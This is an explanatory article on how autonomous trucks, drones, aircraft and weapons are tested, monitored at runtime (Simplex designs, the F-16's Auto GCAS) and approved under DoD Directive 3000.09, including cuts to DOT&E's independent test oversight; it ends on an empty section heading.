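The Department of Defense manual on operational testing calls for tracking how AI models perform under adversarial attack. Such tests can find weaknesses, but testers can't infer a failure rate from an unsuccessful attack, because they don't know how hard or how cleverly an enemy will try. Friendly forces also change the conditions in which a system is used. The department's guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb, which was designed for fixed targets such as buildings, but crews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles.

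Software updates weaken old evidence in a similar way. If the 300 clean runs were split equally among three versions of the software, each version has only 100, and its upper limit is 3%. Waymo combines miles from all its software releases and says that separating them would leave too little data for each. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect on safety. But Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted by Sataua, cautioned that the cars may now be quite different from the ones that drove many of those miles.

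### Reusing old evidence

Throwing away all earlier results after every change would be wasteful. *Bayesian* methods let an assessor keep some of that evidence by starting with a belief about how likely the system is to fail and updating it as new results come in. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence can support, and the calculation uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with them.

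*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this to a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In the example, the assessor is 80% confident that the chance of failure in each season is at most 1 in 10,000 per driving situation, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The goal is to show that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

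After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises the figure to about 89.9%. The 1,000 winter results can replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The method also requires a good reason to think the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, so a company that had tested only in summer couldn't use it to justify driving in winter. The paper leaves software changes for future work.

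Beliefs held before testing can matter more than the testing. Jones quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher, who recalled his 1993 work with Bev Littlewood on airliners. The limited flying that engineers could do before certification added almost nothing to the case for a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident per hour. Their confidence had to come from other evidence, such as the design, and Strigini and Littlewood doubted that this evidence was strong enough. Strigini still defended the RAND calculation because it identifies safety claims that would be too optimistic even if nothing ever changed.

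Engineers can also gather evidence as the fleet grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys vehicles in stages. It calculates a cautious prediction of failure-free operation over a limited period, and safe driving during that period supports the next prediction. Some people are still exposed to risk while the uncertainty is greatest, but fewer than if the whole fleet were deployed at once.

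Military testers want to combine evidence in this way too. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), a report for DOT&E, describes Bayesian methods that combine results from manufacturers, developmental tests, simulations and operational tests. Thousands of easy runs by the manufacturer could outweigh a few realistic ones, so the assessor has to justify how much each source should count.

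### Covering combinations of conditions

The Department of Defense guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action. *Combinatorial testing*, one of the methods the Department's manual suggests, reduces the number that must be tested by covering every combination of only a few factors at a time.

The earlier example of five factors with ten settings each has 100,000 full combinations but only 1,000 pairs of settings, such as dusk with heavy rain. Each run includes ten pairs, so about 120 well-chosen runs can cover every pair. These runs are good for finding faults that depend on two conditions, but they can miss a fault that needs three, such as dusk, heavy rain and a gravel road together.

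Full coverage also doesn't give a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues point out that even after testers cover 100% of their chosen combinations, the remaining risk is unknown, because coverage doesn't account for how often each combination occurs. Measured coverage depends on how testers divide continuous quantities. If they treat all rain above 10 mm an hour as one setting, a single run at 11 mm an hour counts as coverage for cloudbursts too.

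Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing dozens of these could prevent fewer failures than fixing one common fault. Ordinary driving tends to reveal the common faults, while tests designed around dangerous situations can find rare but deadly ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better.

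### Simulation and rare events

A simulator can produce a million runs without a failure overnight. The formula then gives an upper limit of three failures per million runs, but only for the simulated truck. Testers can check the simulator by repeating some of its scenarios with the real truck. If the simulator predicts a 1% failure rate at dusk and the real truck fails in six of 100 runs, the testers should stop relying on the simulator for dusk conditions, because the chance of six or more failures would be only about 1 in 1,900 if the prediction were right.

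Agreement between the simulator and real runs is harder to interpret. If the simulator predicts one failure in a million runs, 100 real runs without a failure agree with it, but a truck that actually fails in 1% of runs would also complete 100 without a failure 37% of the time. According to Zhao and colleagues, researchers still lack rigorous ways to measure how realistic a simulator is and convert that into a level of risk. Their paper proposes an early version of such a measure.

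*Rare-event sampling* makes simulation more efficient by testing dangerous situations much more often than they occur, then weighting the results by how often they do occur. Suppose a person steps out from behind a parked van once in 10,000 trips. Testers simulate this 1,000 times, and the truck hits the person 20 times, or 2%. The risk from this situation is 0.02/10,000, or two collisions per million trips. Testers would have needed to simulate about 10 million randomly chosen trips to see the situation 1,000 times.

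The answer is only as accurate as the estimate of how often people step out. If they actually step out once in 1,000 trips, the risk is ten times higher.

Waymo used simulation to get some evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the sequence of events, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is useful evidence that the software can avoid crashes that people cause, but the test can't show whether it would cause new kinds of crash that human drivers don't.

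### Growth curves

The Department of Defense guidebook also recommends measuring how quickly a system improves. Testers count events such as major failures, minor failures, losses of control and wrong decisions, and plot them over time. They then fit a *performance growth curve*, which predicts when the system will be good enough.

Suppose the truck has eight major failures in its first 100 hours of testing, four in the next 100 and two in the next. If the number keeps halving, the truck will reach a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours after about 800 more hours of testing. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 30,000 hours without a failure. A programme manager can reasonably use this trend to plan the next trial or to notice that repairs aren't working. But it would be a mistake to lift a restriction because the truck should, according to the trend, be safe by now.

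According to the guidebook, testers can choose the wrong kind of curve or estimate it badly, and most models don't account for changes in the environment. If the truck moves from dry roads to muddy ones, failures may rise even as the software improves. If testers start choosing easier routes, failures will fall without any improvement in the software. Zhao and colleagues note that growth models sometimes make seriously wrong predictions even for a system they usually fit well. They are especially unreliable for software that rarely fails, where a shortcut would be most useful.

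## How is a restriction enforced while the system is running?

An authority can enforce a limit by giving the operator a rule, writing the limit into the system's own software, or adding an independent monitor that can take control. It can also combine these methods. For example, an army that wants its supply truck to stay below 12 m/s in heavy rain could put the limit in the supervisor's manual, program the driving software to obey it, and fit a second computer that brakes if the truck goes faster.

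A rule in a manual is a weak remedy, as the truck's speed limit showed, but a sensible operator can go beyond it, for instance by slowing down for a crowd that the manual doesn't mention. A limit in the driving software doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but the same software may contain the fault. If it misreads the rain sensor, or an update accidentally resets the limit, the truck will speed up while reporting normal operation. An independent monitor can catch both mistakes, but it is the most expensive of the three because someone has to build it, test it and keep it from interfering when nothing is wrong.

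### How runtime assurance works

Engineers call the independent monitor and its backup *runtime assurance*. The classic design is the *Simplex architecture*, which dates from 1998, according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*. In the truck, it would work like this:

1. An untrusted controller, such as learned driving software, drives the truck most of the time.
2. A monitor repeatedly checks the truck's speed, position and surroundings.
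3. If the truck is about to become unsafe, the monitor operates a switch that disconnects the driving software.
4. A trusted backup takes over and does something simple, such as braking in a straight line.
5. The monitor may hand control back once the danger has passed.

Engineers only have to prove that the monitor, switch and backup work. These are much simpler than the driving software, which may be impossible to prove safe. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out that this proof gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes.

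Civil aviation has a standard for this design, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written with uncrewed aircraft in mind. It adds an *input manager*, which checks data before they reach the monitor and the backup. It also requires designers to account for every delay between a sensor reading and the end of the recovery. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the trusted parts must meet the level of assurance the untrusted function would otherwise have needed.

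ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed main controller. Suppose the backup fails once in every 1,000 activations. If the driving software needs the backup once in 10,000 hours, the truck will have an accident about once in 10 million hours. If it needs the backup every 10 hours, the truck will have an accident about every 10,000 hours.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends runtime assurance during testing too, as a "deterministic 'wrapper'" around the autonomy, meaning one that always gives the same response to the same input. With this protection, testers can try riskier manoeuvres and unfamiliar algorithms. The guidebook lists the drawbacks as extra complexity, computing load and testing, and says a safe boundary is hard to define when many variables matter at once. It also suggests using machine learning in monitors to spot anomalies.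 A learned monitor might detect more, but it would lose much of the simplicity that makes the wrapper easier to trust than the software inside it.

### When the monitor has to take over

A monitor that waits until a limit is broken will usually be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. ASTM's standard separates the outer bounds, which the system must never cross, from a *trigger threshold* inside them.

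A monitor that enforces a *geofence*, a virtual boundary around the area where a vehicle may operate, must act before the vehicle reaches the boundary. Suppose a drone flies at 20 m/s and its backup system can slow it at 4 m/s² until it hovers. It needs 50 metres to stop. If the monitor and motors take a second to respond, the drone covers another 20 metres, and its position estimate may be off by 5 metres. The monitor must therefore act while the drone is still at least 75 metres inside the fence.

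In a square field 300 metres across, a 75-metre margin would let the drone fly freely only in the middle 150 by 150 metres, a quarter of the area. At 10 m/s, the drone would need a margin of only 27.5 metres and could use two-thirds of the field. Lowering the speed limit can therefore allow a looser limit on where the drone may fly.

Engineers can calculate the safe region in advance, or the monitor can keep simulating what would happen if the backup took over now. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. In one of the paper's case studies, the method prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural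 networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it does this as soon as the drone is back inside the threshold, the main software may steer the drone straight at the fence again, and control could switch back and forth several times a second. Designers can prevent this by making the backup finish its manoeuvre first, or by requiring a person to approve the return. Another kind of filter avoids abrupt switching by changing each command only as much as safety requires, though it needs more computing power.

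### Limits that come from the monitor

Runtime assurance works only where the monitor can recognise the danger and a backup can deal with it. ASTM calls this overlap the system's *coverage* and requires designers to keep the system inside it.

Suppose the truck's monitor works in rain but not in fog, and its backup pulls onto the hard shoulder. Together they protect the truck in rain on a road with a shoulder, but not in fog or in a tunnel too narrow to have a shoulder. The army can develop a backup that works in such tunnels or ban the truck from them, even if its driving software has never failed in one.

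### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

The best-documented example of runtime assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. The pilot is the untrusted controller in this design, because a pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long.

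The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started a recovery now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path is about to meet the terrain, an autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Pilots train to make the same manoeuvre, which helped them accept the system.

The designers ranked preventing collisions only third among their goals, after doing no harm and not interfering with the mission. Skoog, the project's NASA manager, explains in the presentation *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* that "do no harm" means acting only when reasonably certain not to make things worse. The system therefore stays off during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a component it relies on has failed. Preventing collisions came last because pilots can turn the system off, and they would soon do so if it annoyed them.

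Engineers had to find out how long the system could wait before starting a recovery. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run they rated the timing and their anxiety. The engineers concluded that pilots would not regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. With zero seconds to spare, the recovering aircraft would just scrape the ground. An F-16 flying at 400 knots covers about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds.

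Under Skoog's test plan, the team would approach this point gradually. They would simulate every run, start with at least four seconds to spare, and then work down through three and two seconds to 1.5. They would stop earlier if the crew became uncomfortable, and a control room could call off any run. The programme's last flight went through the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada to check for unwanted recoveries at low level, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. Engineers later adjusted the path predictions, altitude margins and pilot controls to reduce unwanted activations further, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

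By autumn 2010 the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. (*Keeping the warfighter safe* gives the total as more than 2,000.) If the 1,670 recoveries were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.2%. They probably weren't, because the team repeated similar dives at the same few sites, so they are weaker evidence than 1,670 independent recoveries would be.

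In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then pulled it up, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin helped develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system, and its page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's page refers to 2020 as still to come, so the current total may be higher. Neither page reports how often the system activated unnecessarily or failed to prevent a crash. Even so, the saved aircraft would very probably have hit the ground without it, and few safety devices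 have such direct evidence that they work.

The US Navy is due to begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up installation on Taiwan's jets after an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). New flight software arrived in July, but the two countries still had to test it. Even a monitor with a long record on one version of an aircraft needs new tests on another.

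### False alarms and the off switch

In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots about Auto GCAS. The pilots' trust depended mainly on the system's ability to avoid false alarms. They also valued its reliability, the familiar manoeuvre, and two arrows on the cockpit display that moved together as a recovery approached. In a separate study, one pilot predicted that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single false recovery.

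The interviews covered only a small group of specialists, so we can't tell from them how often ordinary pilots would turn the system off. But the concern is reasonable, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose the truck meets a real danger once in 10,000 trips, and its monitor gives a false alarm on 1% of trips. The truck will brake needlessly about 100 times for each real emergency. If half the crews then disconnect the monitor, one that catches 99% of dangers will prevent only about half the accidents, which is fewer than one that catches 80% and stays connected.

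Designers can let users adjust the margin instead of removing the off switch. Auto GCAS has a normal mode and a mode for low flying, whose smaller margins give less protection but cause fewer unwanted recoveries.

Too much trust is also a risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could fly more aggressively if they believe the system will always save them, and could use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can go. The system's designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash in past records, and assumed that pilots would fly as they had before.

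### When the monitor shares the fault

A monitor gives little protection against a fault that affects both it and the driving software. Suppose the truck's driving software misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same person about once in 100,000 encounters. But if half of the software's misses come from a dirty camera lens, and the monitor uses the same camera, both will miss about one person in 2,000, or 50 times as many.

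Installing two copies of the same learned model has a similar weakness, because both copies can make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor instead. For example, a radar could check the truck's camera because dirt on the lens would not affect the radar, although a steep hill might block both.

For a geofence, the weakness shared by the drone's autopilot and its monitor is usually their position data. If both use the same satellite receiver, a false signal that places the drone inside the fence will give both the wrong position. A second position estimate from motion sensors could reveal the conflict, but it drifts over time and might not reveal an attack that shifts the satellite position slowly.

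ASTM's input manager is meant to find bad data before the monitor uses them. A simple check can reject a compass reading of 400 degrees but would accept a compass stuck at 90. To catch that, the input manager has to compare the compass with something else, such as the aircraft's turns. Auto GCAS has similar checks so that a failed navigation unit can't make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. If the checks find a fault in a component Auto GCAS needs, it doesn't activate. This is sensible when a conscious pilot is flying, but an uncrewed aircraft would need another backup.

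### Recognising the edge of the operating envelope

Some limits are easy to monitor. A system can use a clock to enforce a daylight rule and a map to keep a truck out of a village. It is much harder to recognise when a camera image is too unlike the training data for the software to interpret reliably.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex layer that would let the learned controller keep its authority only while the assumptions behind its safety case held. This limits the damage from unfamiliar conditions if its monitor can detect when an assumption has failed, which is the difficult part.

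A monitor can score how much each new image differs from the training images and trigger the fallback above a certain score. If it wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images and the camera takes 10 a second, it will give a false alarm about every two seconds. If it waited for five flagged images in a row, and the errors were independent, false alarms would come only about every 90 hours of driving. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so a single odd shadow could trigger all five. The wait also takes half a second, in which a truck at 12 m/s travels 6 metres.

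A detector may flag an unfamiliar but harmless image, such as a brightly painted house, or miss a new danger on a familiar-looking road. Tests should therefore count both the harmless novelties it flags and the failures it misses.

### Fallbacks that create their own danger

Every fallback is safe only in some conditions. A ground vehicle or a hovering drone can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup might circle over an empty area until someone can land it. Stopping can also be dangerous, as the Navy's idle drone boats showed, and a truck that stops just beyond a bend may be hit from behind.

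The most drastic fallback is to end the flight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German study of low-flying cargo aircraft that would keep to unpopulated areas. If an aircraft crossed its geofence, the monitor would terminate the flight before it reached a populated area. The aircraft and its cargo would be lost, but people on the ground would be protected if the monitor acted in time.

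A system may need several fallbacks, ranked by preference. The truck could drive to the next lay-by if its steering and sensors work, pull onto the shoulder if they are failing, and stop in its lane only as a last resort. ASTM requires the monitor to have a priority scheme when more than one fallback is available.

A system that avoids each immediate danger may still end up without a fallback. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most runtime filters concentrate on immediate matters such as collisions and don't check whether a vehicle can still complete its route, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Suppose a drone can fly 10 kilometres on one battery and its fallback is to return home. It flies 4 kilometres out, then makes 3 kilometres of safe detours around obstacles. It is still 4 kilometres from home but has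 only enough battery for 3. A monitor that checked whether the drone could still get home would have turned it back earlier.

### What a supervisor can do in a few seconds

A person can also be the backup. Nagarajan and colleagues note that autonomous flight tests, including those of the X-62A, commonly rely on a safety pilot. This works best when the pilot is alert, has little else to do and can feel what the aircraft is doing. Someone supervising several trucks remotely has none of these advantages.

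Suppose the supervisor needs three seconds to notice a person in the road and press the stop button, and the radio link adds half a second. A truck at 12 m/s travels 42 metres before it starts to brake and another 18 while braking. In heavy rain its sensors detect people at only 24 metres, so it would reach the person before the command arrived. To rely on the supervisor alone in such rain, the army would have to limit the truck to about 20 km/h. The supervisor can still enforce limits that don't require a quick reaction, such as keeping the truck out of a village.

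A warning or an attentive supervisor may achieve little, as the Arizona incident shows. The student's instructor, watching from another jet, ordered a recovery three times, and a voice in the student's cockpit warned about the altitude and then said to pull up. The student was unconscious and could not respond. A conscious operator may also fail to intervene, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

Human intervention can also make a system less safe. The Auto GCAS test team at first let pilots override the system at any time, because pilots insisted on having the final say. This reduced protection. Skoog, quoted by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, said that a pilot who overrode a recovery in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The fielded system still has an override, which is a reasonable compromise because the software could be wrong and the pilot may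 know it.

### Disengaging the software and going back a version

The Department of Defense manual doesn't specify how bad performance must be to trigger automatic disengagement or a return to earlier software, or how quickly either must take effect, so each programme has to decide.

Disengagement can protect one machine within seconds, but only if something else takes over. Turning off the driving software in a moving truck without a backup would leave nobody in control. Going back to an earlier version of the software takes longer and deals with a fault across the fleet. An army might do this if several trucks brake too late after an update.

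Returning to an earlier software version also brings back its faults. Suppose version 6 often missed pedestrians at dusk, so the army allowed it to drive only in daylight. Version 7 fixed this and the army lifted the limit, but the new version sometimes releases the brakes too early. If the army went back to version 6 to avoid the brake fault, it would also have to restore the daylight limit, preferably by storing each version's limits with its software so that both change together.

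## How do armed forces set limits from test results?

Armed forces set most limits on an autonomous weapon when they approve it. Testers report where the weapon works, lawyers check whether its use would be legal, and senior officials decide what the approval covers. The fullest public account of this process is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive sets out what a weapon must show in tests and who must approve it before troops get it. It does not ban any particular weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters, according to Breaking Defense.

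### What the tests have to show

The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will meet three requirements. It must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. It must finish each engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. It must also be robust enough that failures are unlikely and do little harm.

The directive doesn't give a number for how much confidence is sufficient. It ties the standard to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon for use near a town needs stronger evidence than one for the open sea. Programme officials have to set the numerical limits. If they decided that a munition may strike a wrong target at most once in 1,000 launches, they would need about 3,000 launches without such a mistake to show that it meets the limit. Few programmes could afford that many launches,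 so officials would have to rely heavily on simulation.

A weapon that can't complete an engagement within its limits must break off or get further input from its operator before it continues. For example, a loitering munition might be allowed to hunt for radar vehicles inside a square 5 kilometres across for 20 minutes. In the last minute, it might be following a vehicle towards the edge of the square. It can send the operator a request for more time or space, but if the enemy is jamming the radio, no reply will arrive and it has to break off. Testers therefore need to try it with a dead link and with an operator who replies late, and fail it if it goes past its limits without a reply.

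Breaking off an attack also takes time. If the munition dives at 60 metres per second and needs two seconds to pull away, it can't abort in the last 120 metres. A vehicle driving at 15 metres per second covers 30 metres in those two seconds, so the munition shouldn't enter the last 120 metres if its target is a moving vehicle less than 30 metres from the boundary.

Testing must also confirm that trained operators can tell from the controls which actions they perform and which the weapon will take by itself, what state the weapon is in, and how to switch its functions on and off. These testing requirements apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, and whether or not the independent testing office, DOT&E, is overseeing it.

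### Two senior approvals

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, which starts once engineers have reviewed a preliminary design, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior officer, decide both times. The third official is the under secretary for research for the early decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the later one. A working group of lawyers, engineers, planners and testers advises them. DOT&E has a representative in the group, but its director is not one of the approving officials.

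The early decision rests on a design and a plan, and the later one on results:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it. | The controls, training and tactics have demonstrably allowed them to. |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action. | Tests have assessed performance in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. |
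| Failures | The design makes them unlikely and limits the harm. | The safeguards are in place, along with a way to spot changes that could cause failures. |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review. | Lawyers have completed the full review. |

An approval works as a limit because it covers only certain algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. If the officials approved the imaginary munition for deserts, a version meant for cities would need a new review. A commander who used the desert version in a city would break a separate rule, which requires commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing and certification. Both rules apply even if the approval doesn't explicitly rule out cities.

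Only a substantial difference takes a weapon outside its approval, so a lot depends on how the officials read "substantially", which outsiders can't see. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). They still said little three years later, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The procedure is public, but outsiders can't tell how often a test result has led the reviewers to attach a condition, or whether they have ever refused a weapon.

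### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
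- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

The Edda turret on the self-driving trucks at Fort Bragg is semi-autonomous because a person authorises each shot. If the Army let it select and shoot drones by itself while an operator watched, the turret could still avoid the senior review, because it would be defending an uncrewed vehicle against equipment. If nobody supervised it, or if it could select soldiers as targets, the three officials would have to approve it.

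Exempt weapons must still go through realistic testing, and the Pentagon's purchasing rules are supposed to make programmes record why a weapon is exempt. This matters most for the supervised defensive weapons, which can kill people by mistake, as Patriot batteries did in 2003.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's section on testing, so on a plain reading a weapon fielded under a waiver still needs tests, but the officials who would have checked them in the review no longer do so. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of waivers under the directive, listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

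### What operational testers have to supply

Much of the evidence for the fielding decision comes from operational testers, who work under DoDM 5000.101, the Department of Defense manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems. They must keep a separate set of test data, define the full range of conditions in which a system will operate, collect evidence, and explain how the system performs across that range. An approving official can use such results to limit what the system may do.

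The manual also requires testers to:

- look for conditions that could push the system outside its expected bounds, and choose test cases accordingly;
- decide in advance what would count as enough testing, for instance by measuring how closely the test data match the real surroundings;
- record unexpected behaviour;
- judge each AI model separately and then all of them working together.

To test a system against attack, testers must try to deceive it, corrupt its data and extract information from it. Each model also needs a *model card*, a short document listing its intended use, measured performance and limitations. A restriction can start as a note on this card that nobody has tested the model in snow.

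Testers can do little of this without the developer's data. The manual tells them to work with the programme manager on contracts that give them access to the models, the training data and the developer's computing environment. Timing matters because a company has less reason to grant this access once it has won the contract.

The manual excludes both reinforcement learning and generative AI, which produces text, images or plans. A weapon that uses either still needs testing and approval under the directive, but its testers have no agreed procedure to follow.

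### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors deployed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It also calls for rigorous testing, an AI test range and standard test methods. A yearly review has some merit, given that the 2012 version of the directive lasted more than ten years.

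The deadline was 3 September. The update was still pending when Tan wrote about it in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since. The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to the process.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon about the risks of a quick rewrite and asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or left commanders and operators less able to use their judgement. There is no text yet, so nobody can say whether it will do any of these. The last revision lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits, according to experts quoted by Breaking Defense.

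CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a broader definition of a weapon, one that includes the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. Testers would then examine the software as well as the drone, because a drone may hit every point it receives and still kill the wrong people if software elsewhere chose the points badly.

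### Fewer independent testers

The rules stayed the same, but DOT&E, the office that checks the testing, shrank. In May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Its civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the administration's budget request for the following year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

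The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 to 173, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. That is a fall of about a third, but the posts fell by about three-quarters. The number of programmes per civilian post therefore rose from about two to almost six.

Some removals were routine. GAO found that some programmes had finished testing, ended or merged, while DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. But the list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes for years, and routine removals alone would not normally cause such a sudden drop.

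DOT&E staff told GAO that they were covering more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". According to Defense News, they pointed to gaps in expertise on electronic warfare. These gaps are among the most serious for autonomous weapons, because jamming is the most common reason a weapon does well on a test range but poorly at the front.

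GAO found that the cuts created a risk, but it did not identify a fielded weapon that had problems because of them. Such a case would be hard to find. If nobody measures how a drone performs under jamming, any weakness goes unrecorded and cannot be used to set a limit. The public knows about the gaps in the 2019 Knifefish trial because DOT&E reported them.

The Pentagon justified the reorganisation by citing duplication and projected savings of $300 million. The duplication argument has some merit, because each service has its own operational test agency, and those agencies run most of the tests. However, each agency belongs to the service that wants the weapon. The directive still requires the agencies to test programmes that have left the DOT&E list, but an outsider no longer approves the test plan and judges the results.

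DOT&E already oversaw few of the weapons programmes that use a faster buying route called the middle tier of acquisition. In fiscal 2024 it received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of these programmes. By February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of about 110, Scanlon reports.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have been the most persistent critics. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), they called the cuts reckless and complained that Hegseth cited a "comprehensive internal review" but refused to release any study behind it. They also said that DOT&E removed 94 programmes from its list on 7 August 2025, two days after the Pentagon told Warren the list had 251. These numbers don't quite match GAO's, probably because the list changed during the year. The letter also cites press reports that the cuts were retaliation for DOT&E's decision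 to oversee Golden Dome, a planned missile shield. Retaliation would be more serious than a search for savings, but the letter offers no proof of that motive beyond those reports.

GAO has also argued that the services should improve their testing rules. In a separate report, it made 13 recommendations, including involving testers when a programme plans its purchases, testing repeatedly with detailed software replicas of the weapon, and asking users for their views throughout. According to GAO, the Pentagon agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five, and rejected one.

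### The test reports leave the website

In August 2026 DOT&E's public reports disappeared from its website, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The Pentagon described this as "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. An enemy could learn from a report that a drone performs badly under jamming, but DOT&E had long kept its more sensitive findings in classified versions. The files were also still on the website on 17 August with only the links removed, according to POGO, which then posted copies. Removing the links inconveniences journalists and congressional aides much more than foreign intelligence services.

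The Pentagon could still base limits on the classified reports. The loss affects people who relied on the public versions to check whether a limit was missing, including allied buyers, researchers and soldiers who have to use the equipment.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

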